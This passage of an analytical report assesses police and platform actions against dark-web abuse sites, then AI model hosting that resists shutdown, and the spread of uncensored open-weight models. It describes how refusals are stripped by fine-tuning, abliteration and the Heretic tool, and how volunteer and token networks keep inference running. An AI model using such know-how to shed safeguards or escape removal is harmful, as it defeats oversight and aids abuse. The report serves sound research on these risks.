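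In their main test, Lee and colleagues picked out their own server from about 12,000 traffic records in all 97 attempts. This evidence is limited because the attempts were overlapping one-hour stretches from three runs, and the records came from only about 1,200 machines. The researchers conclude that the method is practical for a large network operator, but they don't claim to know how often it would succeed across Tor.

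The same method could seriously harm lawful users, because it would also find a newsroom's drop box or a dissident's server. Tor's existing tools for disguising traffic made no difference, since they alter details too fine to appear in these records. Regularly moving a server to a new IP address might help, though Lee and colleagues think no single defence is enough. They have shared their results with Tor's security team. Any fix will also protect abuse sites.

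### Identifying a site's users

Police who find a server can close the site at once or use it to find the visitors. After taking over Playpen's server in February 2015, the FBI kept the site running for 13 days and sent visitors code that exploited a flaw in their browsers and reported their real IP addresses. The FBI used a single warrant to reach more than 8,000 computers in 120 countries.

This made the FBI a distributor of abuse images for nearly two weeks. The FBI also kept the flaw secret. Mozilla, whose Firefox browser is the basis for Tor Browser, asked a court to have the flaw disclosed so that it could fix it, and prosecutors dropped at least one case rather than reveal the flaw. Lawful Tor users may have been exposed to it in the meantime.

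Payment tracing avoids both problems. Welcome to Video took Bitcoin, whose ledger is public and permanent, so investigators could follow payments back to exchanges that had checked their customers' identities. In October 2019 the US Department of Justice announced the arrest of 337 users around the world and the rescue of at least 23 children. The evidence was still available even though police had closed the site a year and a half earlier.

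German and Dutch police seized a much larger site, Kidflix, on 11 March 2025. According to Europol's account, reposted by CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain, about 1.8 million users had logged on since April 2022. They paid in cryptocurrency for tokens that unlocked videos, and could also earn tokens by uploading videos or checking titles and descriptions. The investigation led to 79 arrests and protected 39 children. Police identified 1,393 suspects by analysing payments, according to The Hacker News (2025).

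On a site like Kidflix, that method would miss anyone who earned all their tokens by uploading, because they would never have made a payment. Uploaders are probably more likely than viewers to be abusing children themselves. The method doesn't miss all abusers, though, since police found that some of those arrested had abused children.

The Record points out that the Kidflix suspects are only a fraction of the site's users. About one in 1,300 users was identified as a suspect, and about one in 23,000 was arrested. The Brazilian operation that Divakarmurthy and colleagues studied led to almost 70 arrests and the rescue of six children. Their data covers 9,280 users of the forum, which gives roughly one arrest per 130 users. These ratios are rough because one person can open many accounts and arrests continue for years. A Council of Europe page describes a Kidflix suspect whom Albanian police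 arrested in Tirana after receiving German intelligence.

Europol also reported that most of the Kidflix suspects matched records in its databases, and took this as proof that most offenders are repeat offenders. But the suspects are fewer than one in a thousand of the users, and police may find it easier to identify people they already have on file, so the match rate among the other users could be much lower.

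Monero is designed to prevent payment tracing, but it hasn't protected all its users. NRK's *Kripos* (2026) reports that police arrested 28 men suspected of using it to buy access to dark web forums. Kripos, Norway's national criminal investigation service, led the operation and had developed its own method for tracing Monero. The South China Morning Post's *Norway police says 28 arrested in international child porn operation* (2026) reports that the arrests took place in seven countries. The arrests don't show that Monero is traceable in general, since the method may depend on mistakes that only some buyers make. If the method works widely, it also exposes drug vendors who moved to Monero and people who use it for lawful privacy.

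### Closing fake sites

The largest takedown by number of sites removed almost no abuse material. eucrim's *Operation Alice Exposes Fraudulent CSAM Platform* describes how police from 23 countries shut down more than 373,000 onion addresses in March 2026. One man in China had run them all over about five years. More than 90,000 of the addresses advertised CSAM "packages" for Bitcoin, but he never delivered any. He also made fake offers of hacking and other criminal services.

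For comparison, the Tor Project estimated that the whole network had around 800,000 onion services in 2025. The two figures aren't equivalent, since the 373,000 accumulated over years, but a single scammer clearly accounted for a large share of the addresses. This supports the suspicion that many sites advertising CSAM have none. It affects the estimate that a fifth of distinct sites share CSAM less than it might seem, because Nurmi and colleagues removed duplicates before counting.

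Closing the fake shops may have helped people looking for real ones, since they now have fewer scams to fall for. More usefully, the operation identified 440 customers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Operation Alice Takes Down 370,000+ Dark Web Sites* describes the scam as a useful honeypot for police and reports that investigations into more than 100 of those customers are continuing. Such scams may not be unusual. In June 2026, police in Bremen arrested a 37-year-old suspected of making large sums from fake CSAM sites, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Spezialkräfte nehmen mutmaßlichen Betreiber von Darknet-Seite fest*.

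### What stays online

Meanwhile, many of the sites that researchers report stay up. Rodriguez Barredo-Valenzuela and colleagues told Spanish police about every CSAM site in their April 2022 data, yet 78 of the 159 were still running in December 2023 and 45 in March 2025. (Their paper also gives the starting number as 165.)

The decline was steady, with the number halving about every 19 months in both periods. This is what we'd expect if operators gave up one by one for their own reasons. A major police campaign would more likely have caused a sudden drop, although two follow-up checks could easily miss one. There is no comparison group of unreported sites, so we can't tell from the data whether reporting made any difference.

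Rodriguez Barredo-Valenzuela and colleagues suggest that mirrors, which are extra addresses for the same site, keep a service going after police remove some of its addresses. That is plausible if the mirrors are on separate servers, but if they share one, a single seizure takes them all down. Counting mirrors raised the total from 165 sites to 505 pages. One site, which appeared to offer live abuse on camera, had four addresses, and two still worked almost three years later. The operator may have abandoned the other two rather than lost them to police.

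### Removing sites from search

Search engines can act against abuse without finding a server or identifying anybody. Nurmi and colleagues tested the 26 most visited Tor search engines in March 2023. Five tried to block CSAM, and four of the other 21 promoted it.

Search engines can filter out most CSAM sites by their text. Nurmi and colleagues built a list of phrases that correctly identified 85.4% of CSAM sites and wrongly flagged 1.4% of others. If an engine indexed 4,000 distinct sites, a fifth of which shared CSAM, the list would catch about 683 of those 800 sites and miss 117. It would also block about 45 of the 3,200 other sites, so about one blocked site in 16 would be a mistake. Some of the wrongly blocked sites would be lists of links to CSAM, which many people would want to block anyway. The list would do little harm to lawful publishers, and an engine could reduce that harm further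 by letting them appeal.

Paju and colleagues measured how removing a site from search results affects its traffic. For 16 days in spring 2025, Ahmia displayed links to their decoy forums, which received 219,173 visits and 17,056 solved CAPTCHAs, including a small amount of traffic from two text-sharing sites. In the seven days after Ahmia dropped the links, the forums received 1,053 visits and 20 solved CAPTCHAs, and nobody tried to log in. Solved CAPTCHAs fell 99.7%, from about 1,066 a day to about three.

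Ahmia's search malfunctioned on 1 April, which provided a second test. Visits dropped well below their usual level that day and then recovered, so it is very unlikely that people happened to lose interest when the links disappeared.

This is strong evidence that a new site depends on search. The decoys had almost no other source of visitors, because the text-sharing sites displayed their links for only a day. Nobody had a reason to save the addresses either, since the login forms did nothing.

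For the same reasons, it is weak evidence about established sites. Their users can save the address, get a new one from a forum, or try one of the 21 engines that don't filter. Ahmia also inserted the decoy links at random into results for unrelated searches, which is more like advertising a site than listing it, so the drop overstates the effect of an ordinary delisting, even on a new site. Kidflix gained most of its 1.8 million users while Ahmia was blocking CSAM searches, so filtering by a few engines didn't stop a popular site from growing, though Kidflix might have grown faster without it.

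The experiment's decoys went up about two weeks after police seized Kidflix, so some of the demand it found may have come from people who tried to log in to the CSAM forum because they were looking for a replacement.

### Offering searchers help

Three Tor search engines, including Ahmia, respond to CSAM searches with links to self-help programmes. They also displayed a questionnaire, which drew 11,470 responses between May 2021 and February 2023. Asked how often they wanted to stop viewing the material, 48.1% of the 8,566 people who answered said monthly, weekly or nearly every time they viewed it. Another 31.0% didn't want to stop, and 20.9% hadn't thought about it.

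The share of people searching for CSAM who want to stop is probably lower. If nobody who skipped the question wanted to stop, the figure would be 36% of all respondents. The survey was called *Help us to help you* and took 15 to 20 minutes, so it would have attracted people who already wanted help. One person could answer several times. Nurmi and colleagues acknowledge that their volunteers don't represent all CSAM users.

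Even so, thousands of people gave this answer, and few said they had received help. Of the 7,013 people who answered a question about seeking help, 985 had tried to get it, and 728 of those hadn't been able to. Another 1,498 were afraid to ask. A link on a search page costs almost nothing and reaches people whom clinics don't.

There is no measure of what happened next. Nurmi and colleagues argue that the intervention reduces CSAM use because people answer the survey instead of watching, but that could be a pause of only 20 minutes. They also report that people who start a self-help programme are very likely to continue. Neither observation shows whether searchers stopped or moved to another search engine, or whether fewer children were abused as a result.

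This is hard to study because Ahmia doesn't record IP addresses or use cookies, so it can't tell whether the same person comes back. It could still show half of these searchers a help page and the other half a plain refusal, and compare how many in each group start a programme. Measuring later use would require following up with volunteers in the programme.

The evidence for more intensive help is better. Nurmi and colleagues cite Prevent It, a clinical trial that recruited participants on the dark web, as evidence that anonymous online therapy reduces CSAM use. However, most people who click a link won't have a therapist, as the trial's participants did. Another study they cite found that warning messages on a decoy pornography site could reduce access at scale.

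### Hosts and gateways

Bulletproof hosts can ignore complaints, but they still need IP addresses, connections to larger networks and a way to be paid. Governments have tried to cut them off from these through sanctions, which freeze a firm's assets and forbid people under the sanctioning government's jurisdiction to do business with it. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host that had served the ransomware gang LockBit. The US sanctioned Aeza Group in July, and the three governments sanctioned Media Land in November.

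The firms adapted by moving their infrastructure. Aeza moved some to a British company called Hypercore, which the US Treasury then sanctioned too. Stark Industries, another host, had begun shifting its network to other companies before the EU sanctioned it in May 2025, according to the security firm Recorded Future. Each move costs the host money and probably loses it some customers, but nobody seems to have published a before-and-after count of the abuse these firms hosted. Lawful customers can also lose their hosting, although such firms presumably have few.

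Blocklists for IPFS apply at the gateways, and the main public gateways refuse to serve files on a list called Bad Bits. The list contains hashes of the file names so that it can't serve as a directory of bad files. Anyone who runs IPFS software can still fetch a blocked file as long as somebody stores it. Changing a single character in a file also changes the hash that serves as its name, so the new version isn't on the list.

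How much blocking at gateways helps depends on who is visiting. Phishing victims click a link and arrive through a gateway, so a fast blocklist can protect them until the criminal uploads a new copy. People who exchange CSAM have a reason to install the network's software and avoid gateways.

### Attacks for hire and ransomware

The best measurements of police action against online crime other than drug sales concern DDoS-for-hire services (booters). For a small fee, they flood a website or a gamer's connection with traffic until it stops working. Most run on the ordinary web, so this evidence comes from hosting that is easier to seize than hosting on anonymity networks. *Booting the Booters* (Collier et al., 2019) compared five years of attack records with the dates of police actions. Court cases had no consistent effect, and closing individual services reduced attacks only briefly. After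 the FBI combined arrests with the seizure of many services in December 2018, attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks.

Targeted advertising also seems to have worked. From late 2017 to mid-2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought search advertisements telling people who looked for booters that using them was illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks on American ones kept rising. This is better evidence that warning searchers works than anything available for CSAM, though booter customers are often teenagers who may not have known they were breaking the law.

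A later international operation had a similarly short effect. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu et al., 2025) found that more than half of the booters seized in December 2022 returned, typically within a day, but with 80–90% less traffic at their new addresses. Attacks fell by 20–40%, for six weeks at most, and a second round of seizures had almost no effect. Losing a familiar address therefore hurt even established services, at least when their customers were casual.

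Ransomware gangs encrypt a victim's files and demand payment, and many run onion sites where they publish stolen data if the victim refuses. Police have had some success by infiltrating these gangs. The FBI spent seven months in the systems of a gang called Hive before shutting it down in January 2023, and estimates that the decryption keys it gave victims saved them $130 million in ransoms.

Closing a gang's site without arresting its members can go badly. In December 2023 the FBI seized the onion address of the gang ALPHV, but the gang still had the private key. Since anyone with the key can publish a valid descriptor, the two sides retook the address from each other several times. ALPHV then told its partners that they could attack hospitals. In February 2024 one of them attacked Change Healthcare, which processes American medical claims, and the company's owner paid a $22 million ransom.

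That same month, police led by the NCA took over LockBit, then the most active gang. They used its own site to expose it, and revealed that it had kept data that victims had paid to have deleted. LockBit opened new sites within days, but by May the NCA reported that its monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73% and its active partners from 194 to 69. These are the agency's own figures and don't count partners who joined other gangs. Chainalysis estimates that ransomware payments to all gangs fell by about 35% in 2024, to about $814 million. LockBit released new ransomware in September 2025, so the damage to its reputation wasn't permanent.

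### The interventions compared

| Chokepoint | Intervention | Measured effect | Duration | Cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' devices | FBI runs Playpen | Real IP addresses from over 8,000 computers | Effect on total CSAM use unknown | Browser flaw kept secret |
| Payments | Tracing Kidflix customers | 1,393 suspects, 79 arrests at first | Effect on total CSAM use unknown | Some loss of financial privacy |
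| Discovery | Ahmia drops decoy links | Solved CAPTCHAs down 99.7% | Whole week of follow-up | Occasional wrongly blocked site |
| Searchers | Self-help links | None on CSAM use | Unknown | Almost none |
| Hosts | Sanctions, 2025 | Firms moved; abuse not counted | Unknown | Lawful customers cut off |
| Gateways | IPFS blocklist | None found | Until somebody alters the file | Low if the list is accurate |
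| Booter sites | FBI seizures and arrests, 2018 | Attacks down by a third | At least 10 weeks | None known |
| Booter customers | NCA search advertisements | British attacks stopped growing | About six months, while they ran | Almost none |
| Ransomware gang | Takeover of LockBit, 2024 | Its British attacks down 73% | At least three months | None known |

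## How does hosting an AI model differ from hosting a website?

A website sends visitors copies of existing files, so one cheap server can handle thousands of readers. Distributing a model's weights is the same kind of job with a much larger file. But running the model, called inference, takes new computation for every request, often on hardware that costs thousands of dollars or more, so an inference service is easier to stop than the spread of the weights.

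Seizing a server that runs an AI model achieves less than seizing a darknet market, which gives police the market's listings, accounts and escrow money. The model's operator loses an expensive computer but can download the same weights again and load them onto another one.

### How big the weights are

A model's parameters are numbers, and the space they take up depends on how many bits the host uses for each:

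$$\text{bytes} = \frac{\text{parameters} \times \text{bits per parameter}}{8}$$

At 4 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes 35 GB and a trillion-parameter model takes 500 GB. At 16 bits, they take four times as much. Storing parameters in fewer bits is called quantisation, and it reduces accuracy somewhat.

For fast answers, the weights should fit in the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) running the model. High-end gaming cards have 24 or 32 GB, so the 70-billion-parameter model needs two of them. CraftRigs' *Kimi K2.5 and Local AI Coding* recommends a machine with at least 48 GB for that size. For a trillion-parameter model, it recommends eight of Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPUs, which together have 640 GB and cost over $150,000.

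The leading open-weight models are now larger still. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and anyone can download it from the model-sharing site Hugging Face (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). It ranked first among open-weight models and 13th overall on the Agent Arena leaderboard (问舟, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, 2026). Its weights would take up 1.4 TB at 4 bits per parameter.

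Its predecessor, Kimi K3, is a 1.56 TB download because some parameters use more than 4 bits. AMD (2026) ran it on one server with eight of AMD's 288 GiB data-centre GPUs and checked that its answers were correct, but made no claims about speed. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*, presumably to serve many users quickly. 快刀青衣 (2026) estimated in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* that this setup would cost about 17 million yuan (over $2 million) and draw nearly 45 kilowatts.

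A user who can tolerate slow answers needs far less hardware. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token (a word or part of one). It has 896 blocks of parameters called experts and selects 16 of them per token, so about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active at a time. The rest can stay in slower, cheaper memory. sqliteai's program *waste* reads the active parameters from a solid-state drive as it needs them. Downing (2026), in *Homelabber’s second-gen Optane build*, describes a home server with two older gaming cards and a lot of slower memory that produces 3.11 tokens per second. A 500-token answer takes it nearly three minutes, so it could produce at most about 540 such answers a day, which is plenty for its owner but far too few for a public service.

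Copying the weights is easy by comparison. Over a 100-megabit connection, 35 GB takes about 47 minutes and 1.56 TB takes about a day and a half. After that, the owner of the copy needs no connection to use the model.

### Four ways to host a model

The simplest arrangement is to run the model at home. The user has no host, visitors or payment processor, so there is no service to take down. This is also the only arrangement that gives nobody else access.

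An operator could also put an onion service in front of GPUs. Text answers are small, so Tor's extra delay matters little. The onion service can run on a cheap server that passes prompts to a GPU machine elsewhere. If the GPU's owner closes the operator's account, they can rent another machine, load the weights and keep the same onion address.

Hosting a model differs from hosting an ordinary onion site mainly in its running cost. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) priced a rented GPU at $0.56 an hour in tests that mostly used 32 GB gaming cards. Two of those, enough for the 70-billion-parameter model, would cost about $800 a month whether or not anyone used them. Someone publishing political leaflets can ignore hosting costs, but the operator of a public model usually needs donors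 or paying customers, and customers' payments can be blocked. Buying the GPUs ends the dependence on a rental company but adds a large upfront cost.

Volunteers can also pool their machines. Some pools send each request to one machine that holds the whole model, which limits them to models that fit on a volunteer's computer. Others split a model across several machines, so they can run models too large for any one of them.

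Token-paid networks pay their hosts instead of relying on goodwill. *A Survey of Decentralized Physical Infrastructure Network, Research Directions, and Open Challenges* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which people install hardware and earn cryptocurrency tokens, and users spend tokens on the service. In Bittensor, one of the best-known of these networks, suppliers called miners answer requests and validators score the answers. The scores, weighted by how many tokens each validator has staked, determine the payouts. Gaia groups its nodes into "domains", each advertised as providing a particular model and knowledge base. A popular domain can have more than 1,000 nodes.

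### Splitting one request across machines

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer works on the numbers (activations) that the previous one produced. In the volunteer system that *Petals* (2022) introduced, each machine holds a few consecutive layers. The user's software finds a chain of machines that together hold every layer and sends the prompt to the first. Each machine runs its layers and passes the activations to the next, and the end of the chain yields one token. The process repeats for every token because each depends on the ones before it, so a 500-token answer takes about 500 trips along the chain.

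The time for each trip is roughly

$$t = \sum_i \left( c_i + \lambda_i + \frac{d}{b_i} \right)$$

where $c_i$ is the computing time on machine $i$, $\lambda_i$ is the delay on the link to the next machine, $d$ is the amount of data, and $b_i$ is the link's speed. Chen and colleagues measured this with a 30-billion-parameter model on three machines in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, handling 32 requests at once. Each transfer was 416 KB, which takes about 10 ms on the first link (331 megabits per second) and 44 ms on the second (76.5). That accounts for nearly all of the 58 ms they recorded. In a data centre the figure was 10 ms. Communication took up 57% of the total time over the internet, compared with 18% in the data centre.

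When one person is waiting for one answer, the hosts have little data to send, and the delay in sending it matters more than the amount. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) reports about 2.8 tokens per second from an ordinary split model on three distant hosts. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) reports that Petals ran a 176-billion-parameter model at about one step (one token) per second, so a 500-token answer would have taken over eight minutes.

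Newer systems are faster. Chen and colleagues' software produced up to 76% more total output than Petals, but they designed it for jobs that can wait, such as processing large sets of documents. Toth and Oprisa propose a different kind of model that crosses the network once per answer instead of once per token. Its speed at large sizes is encouraging, but they measured it using random weights, and nobody has yet trained a large model of this kind that gives useful answers.

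The original case for splitting a model across hosts was speed. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023) argued that above 50 billion parameters, sending activations over a slow network can be faster than loading layers from a local disk. Mixture-of-experts models weaken this argument, because a home machine doesn't have to read all their weights for every token. The home server that Downing describes ran a 2.8-trillion-parameter model slightly faster than Toth and Oprisa's three hosts ran a much smaller one, though the hardware differed too much for a fair comparison.

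Splitting a model also makes the service depend on many people at once. Kimi K3 would fill at least 65 gaming cards with 24 GB each. If each card were online 90% of the time and nobody held a spare copy of any slice, the full chain would be available 0.1% of the time. With three cards for each slice, or 195 cards, it would be available about 94% of the time. Software can repair some failures. In Petals, the user's computer keeps a record of what it sent to each machine, so a replacement can take over partway through an answer. But someone could stop the pool by removing just the holders of one slice, if they kept doing so as volunteers reloaded it.

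### Checking that a node ran the right model

A node that earns money per answer has a reason to cheat by running a smaller or more heavily quantised model than it advertised. Networks have several ways to catch this:

- **Comparing nodes.** In Gaia's design, validators ask every node in a domain the same questions and flag the outliers.
- **Re-running the request.** A verifier who has the finished answer can feed the whole text through the model in one pass, which is much cheaper than generating it token by token. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VeriLLM*, put the cost at about 1% of the original inference. Their design assumes that most verifiers in the network are honest.
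- **Staking money.** In *EigenAI* (2026), operators put up a deposit, and if somebody disputes an answer, verifiers repeat the computation under identical conditions to see whether it matches.
- **Mathematical proof.** A zero-knowledge proof can establish that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the weights. *TensorCommitments* (2026) gives a cost of 803 seconds per proof for an existing method, which is far too slow for ordinary use.
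- **Secure hardware.** Some processors can sign a statement about which software they are running, but few GPUs support this.

The evidence that comparing nodes' answers can detect a substituted model is weaker than it looks. In *Trust, but Verify*, Yuan, Snewin and colleagues (2025) put 20 factual questions to three models, 25 times each, and converted each answer into a point in 1,536 dimensions, where answers with similar meanings lie close together. They report that the distance between two models' average answers was 32 to 65 times the scatter within a single model. However, they averaged the scatter over the 1,536 dimensions but summed the distance across them, which inflates the ratio by the square root of 1,536, about 39. On a common scale, the distance between models is about as large as the scatter within one. Averages over 25 answers still separate the three models, but a single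 answer is weak evidence of which model produced it. They also didn't test a quantised copy of the same model, which is probably the hardest substitution to detect.

None of these methods checks whether an answer is harmful. A node that runs an uncensored model as promised passes even if it returns instructions for a crime, while a node whose owner adds a filter might fail because its answers would differ from those of its peers or from the re-run. Under Gaia's proposal, nodes that return errors or unusual answers can lose rewards or be suspended, so verification can penalize individual operators for moderating. A network could prevent this by requiring every node to run the same filter, but whoever set that requirement would have the kind of central control that these networks try to avoid.

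### Who can read the prompt

A prompt can reveal much more than a request for a web page, so it matters who sees it. If the user runs the model at home, only the user sees the prompt. An onion service hides the user's IP address from the operator, but the operator can still read and store everything the user types. If the operator rents the GPUs, the firm that owns them may be able to read it too.

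Splitting the model across machines doesn't solve the privacy problem. The Petals project asks people not to send sensitive data to its public pool, because machines that run the layers can recover prompts and answers. OpenHydra, a newer volunteer network, advertises layered encryption and says no peer sees the full query. Encryption protects data between machines, but a machine normally has to decrypt the activations, which depend on the whole prompt, before computing with them. OpenHydra also says it adds noise, which might make recovery harder, but its site doesn't show how much protection this gives.

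*PlanetServe* (2025) describes a pool that hides who sent a request, but its developers have so far tested only a prototype in a public cloud with artificial delays. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) describes another approach, which keeps part of the model on the user's device and sends the rest of the work to an untrusted server.

Proving that a model ran correctly doesn't keep the prompt private. In the *NanoZK* (2026) design, the provider sees the prompt as plain text while proving which model it ran. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, treat integrity, confidentiality and availability as separate properties, and point out that blockchains don't hide data by default. Secure hardware can hide a prompt from the machine's owner, but this would also prevent the owner from noticing abuse.

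### Where resistance to removal is real

| Arrangement | Who can read the prompt | What could stop it | Resistance to removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model at home | Only the user | Seizure of that computer | Real, but it serves only the owner |
| Onion service, rented GPUs | Operator, perhaps the GPU firm | GPU firm, payments, arrest | Real for the address, weak for the GPUs |
| Onion service, owned GPUs | Operator | Arrest, tracing the server, lack of money | About the same as any onion site |
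| Volunteer pool | Machines that run the model | Too few volunteers for one slice | Real while enough people take part |
| Token-paid network | The node and any gateway | Gateway, domain owner, loss of token value | Real for the ledger, often weaker for the service |

Model servers reached through onion addresses have Tor's strengths and weaknesses, so the traffic analysis that Lee and colleagues tested should work on them too. Some hidden chatbots could also be front ends for a commercial company's model. The company can cut those off, so the onion address gives them very little protection.

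Pools and token networks often rely on ordinary websites. The chat application for Petals, for example, ran on a web server that passed prompts to the pool. Closing that server would have shut out casual visitors, but people with the Petals software could still have reached the volunteers' computers directly. A good test of any network that claims nobody can shut it down is whether a user could still send a request to a node and get an answer if the company's website and gateway disappeared.

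Many networks would do badly on this test, or pass only for expert users. *Chutes.ai security/privacy questions* (2026), a forum thread about an inference service built on Bittensor, quotes a privacy policy under which the service collects names and email addresses when people create accounts. A company that runs accounts can close them, and a court can order it to do so, even if thousands of independent machines do the computing. *HadAgent* (Jimenez, Weatherspoon and colleagues, 2026) describes another network, TensorOpera, as centrally orchestrated despite its widely spread GPUs. HadAgent's own design routes every request through "master nodes" and assumes that more than half of them are honest.

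Gaia has similar dependencies. Its domain owners choose the model, supply the test questions and approve new nodes, while a body called the Gaia DAO approves the validators. Pressure on a domain owner could end that domain, though the nodes would keep their copies of the model and could join or start another domain. In VeriLLM, a scheduler relays messages between nodes. Signed records make tampering detectable, but the scheduler can still delay or block a request by refusing to pass it on. Allen and colleagues note that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only".

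## What are uncensored open models used for?

Publishers of uncensored models mostly advertise them for general chat, sexual role-play and fiction, and only about 4% of the models have descriptions that mention offensive security work. The best-documented abuse is sexual imagery, including CSAM, which people make with image models rather than chatbots. Nobody knows what share of requests to uncensored models is abusive, because people can run them on their own computers, where no one else sees the requests.

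### How researchers find the models

Developers usually train open-weight models to refuse some requests before releasing them. Other people can undo this by fine-tuning (training the model further on examples without refusals) or by abliteration (editing the weights to suppress the internal signal that leads to a refusal). They often upload the result to Hugging Face with a word like "uncensored" or "abliterated" in its name, and researchers find these models by searching for those words.

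*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security firm 10a Labs, describes the largest recent search for such models. The firm searched for 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and went through everything that 15 prolific uploaders had published, which gave 17,727 candidates. OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted these in a single pass and rejected 30% as false hits. The rest, published between January 2024 and March 2026, included 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies. Nobody checked a sample by hand, so the error rate is unknown.

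The main reason to trust the total is that a team using a different method got a similar one. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 17,104 text models from Hugging Face and linked each one in a graph to the models and datasets it came from. They labelled 2,436 models from their descriptions and trained software on them, so that it could recognise an uncensored model with no useful description if its parent or training data was uncensored. The software flagged 11,598 models as uncensored, of which 8,647 were compressed copies, leaving about 2,950 originals.

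To test their results, Lin and colleagues gave 55 harmful prompts to 84 of the flagged models. On average, these models answered 69% of the prompts without refusing, compared with 23% for 22 ordinary models.

However, the study counts any model without proper safeguards as uncensored, even if nobody altered it. Its most downloaded "uncensored" model, with 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose model that the French company Mistral released without moderation. Eight of the ten most downloaded are general-purpose models with few or no safeguards, and those eight account for about 44% of all downloads in the study. The abstract cites the most popular models as a sign of the alarming scale of the problem, but much of their popularity probably comes from ordinary research and software development.

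Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) gives a better idea of how often altered models are downloaded. It covers 8,608 model pages found by keyword, with 43.1 million downloads in total, slightly more than the 38.4 million for one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The total for uncensored models is probably lower, because the keywords included "roleplay".

### Copies and base models

10a Labs found 2.4 compressed copies for every original uncensored model, mostly in formats that run on home computers. The people who make the copies are largely different from those who remove the refusals, and they work from public pages without visible coordination. If Hugging Face deletes an original, the copies stay up under other accounts, and some are also on Ollama, a separate service that lets people install a model with one command.

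Open models are harder to remove than most onion sites because unrelated people hold the copies. One operator typically controls all of an onion site's mirrors, so an arrest can take them all down.

The average of 2.4 copies overstates the protection for a typical model, though. A single uploader, huihui-ai, made 192 of the originals, and other people made about 1,800 copies of them, more than nine each. The remaining originals average about 1.9 copies, and some presumably have none. Three accounts made 52% of all the copies. Hugging Face removed one of these accounts, Triangle104, after the researchers collected their data. 10a Labs says that the account's 936 copies persist elsewhere, but it doesn't report how many are still available.

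Lin and colleagues searched five other hosting platforms for the models they had flagged on Hugging Face and found 33% of them, mainly on the Chinese sites OpenCSG and ModelScope. The other two thirds might be on people's own disks, where nobody can count them.

Most uncensored models come from a few families. 10a Labs traced 57% to Western base models and 38% to Chinese ones. Its combined figures put Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen at roughly 30% each, and Google's Gemma and Mistral's models at around 10% each. The Chinese share of new uploads rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025 and has since stayed near half. 10a Labs attributes this to Qwen's wide availability rather than a preference for Chinese models.

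Uploads accelerated after November 2025, when a tool called Heretic let people remove a model's refusals with one command. People published about 89 originals a month before that and about 338 a month afterwards. The models are mostly small. About 41% have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which makes them small enough to run on a laptop but far less capable than the best open-weight models. Sokhansanj found that 20 modified models complied with 80% of unsafe prompts, compared with 19% for unmodified ones, and that some smaller models complied as readily as large ones. The test measured only compliance, and a model that agrees to write malware may not be good at it.

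### What the applications do

Model pages contain little evidence of what people do with the models, so researchers also study the software built on them. 10a Labs searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. It classified 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 as ambiguous.

The 25% figure has several problems. The firm reports only one pass by a language model, with no human check and no measurement of precision or recall. Its definition of malicious covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include lawful erotic fiction. The classification also has no benign category. A program that searches a user's own documents is "ambiguous" if it could serve both good and bad purposes, as nearly any program could.

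The breakdown by function doesn't explain the 25% either. It lists nine dedicated malware generators, 257 cybersecurity tools and 92 tools for sexual role-play or stories, 358 in total. Even if all of them were malicious, at least 53 of the 411 would have to be something else, such as a chatbot.

Two security professionals on Lin and colleagues' team read 1,045 GitHub projects and agreed that 229 use uncensored models. They judged 14 of these (6%) malicious and said most of the rest had benign purposes. All 14 are for sexual role-play or storytelling, a category in which they include HitlerGPT, which imitates Hitler's speeches. They found no GitHub application dedicated to hacking.

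The gap between 6% and 25% may partly reflect a real change, because new applications per month rose about fivefold between mid-2024 and late 2025, and many of the later ones came after the earlier search. But 10a Labs also searched by type of application and followed particular developers, which would turn up more hacking tools. Neither share is a good estimate of criminal use, because the 6% counts adult fiction as malicious and the 25% comes from a model's unchecked classifications.

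The stated purposes are more informative. The first two columns below come from Lin and colleagues, who allowed several purposes per model or service, and the third comes from 10a Labs.

| Stated purpose | Uncensored models on Hugging Face | Web services that run them | GitHub applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat or content | 44% | 29% | 37% |
| Sexual role-play | 30% | 71% | 5% |
| Adult storytelling | 20% | 15% | 1% |
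| Hacking or security | 4% | 19% | 16% |
| Document processing | Not counted | Not counted | 16% |
| Medicine | 3% | Not counted | Not counted |

The large differences between columns come mainly from who uses each channel and how the researchers searched. GitHub is for programmers, while the web services are for people who want something ready to use. The 52 web services came from seven directories, two of which list only sexual chatbots, so the 71% figure is probably too high for web services in general.

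Criminals use these models. Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums for the names of uncensored models and found 32 relevant listings. Twenty advertised services such as WormGPT, and the others gave advice on building a private alternative. Thirty-two isn't many, but the search could only find sellers who name their model, and sellers have good reason to hide that their product is a free download.

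### Sexual imagery

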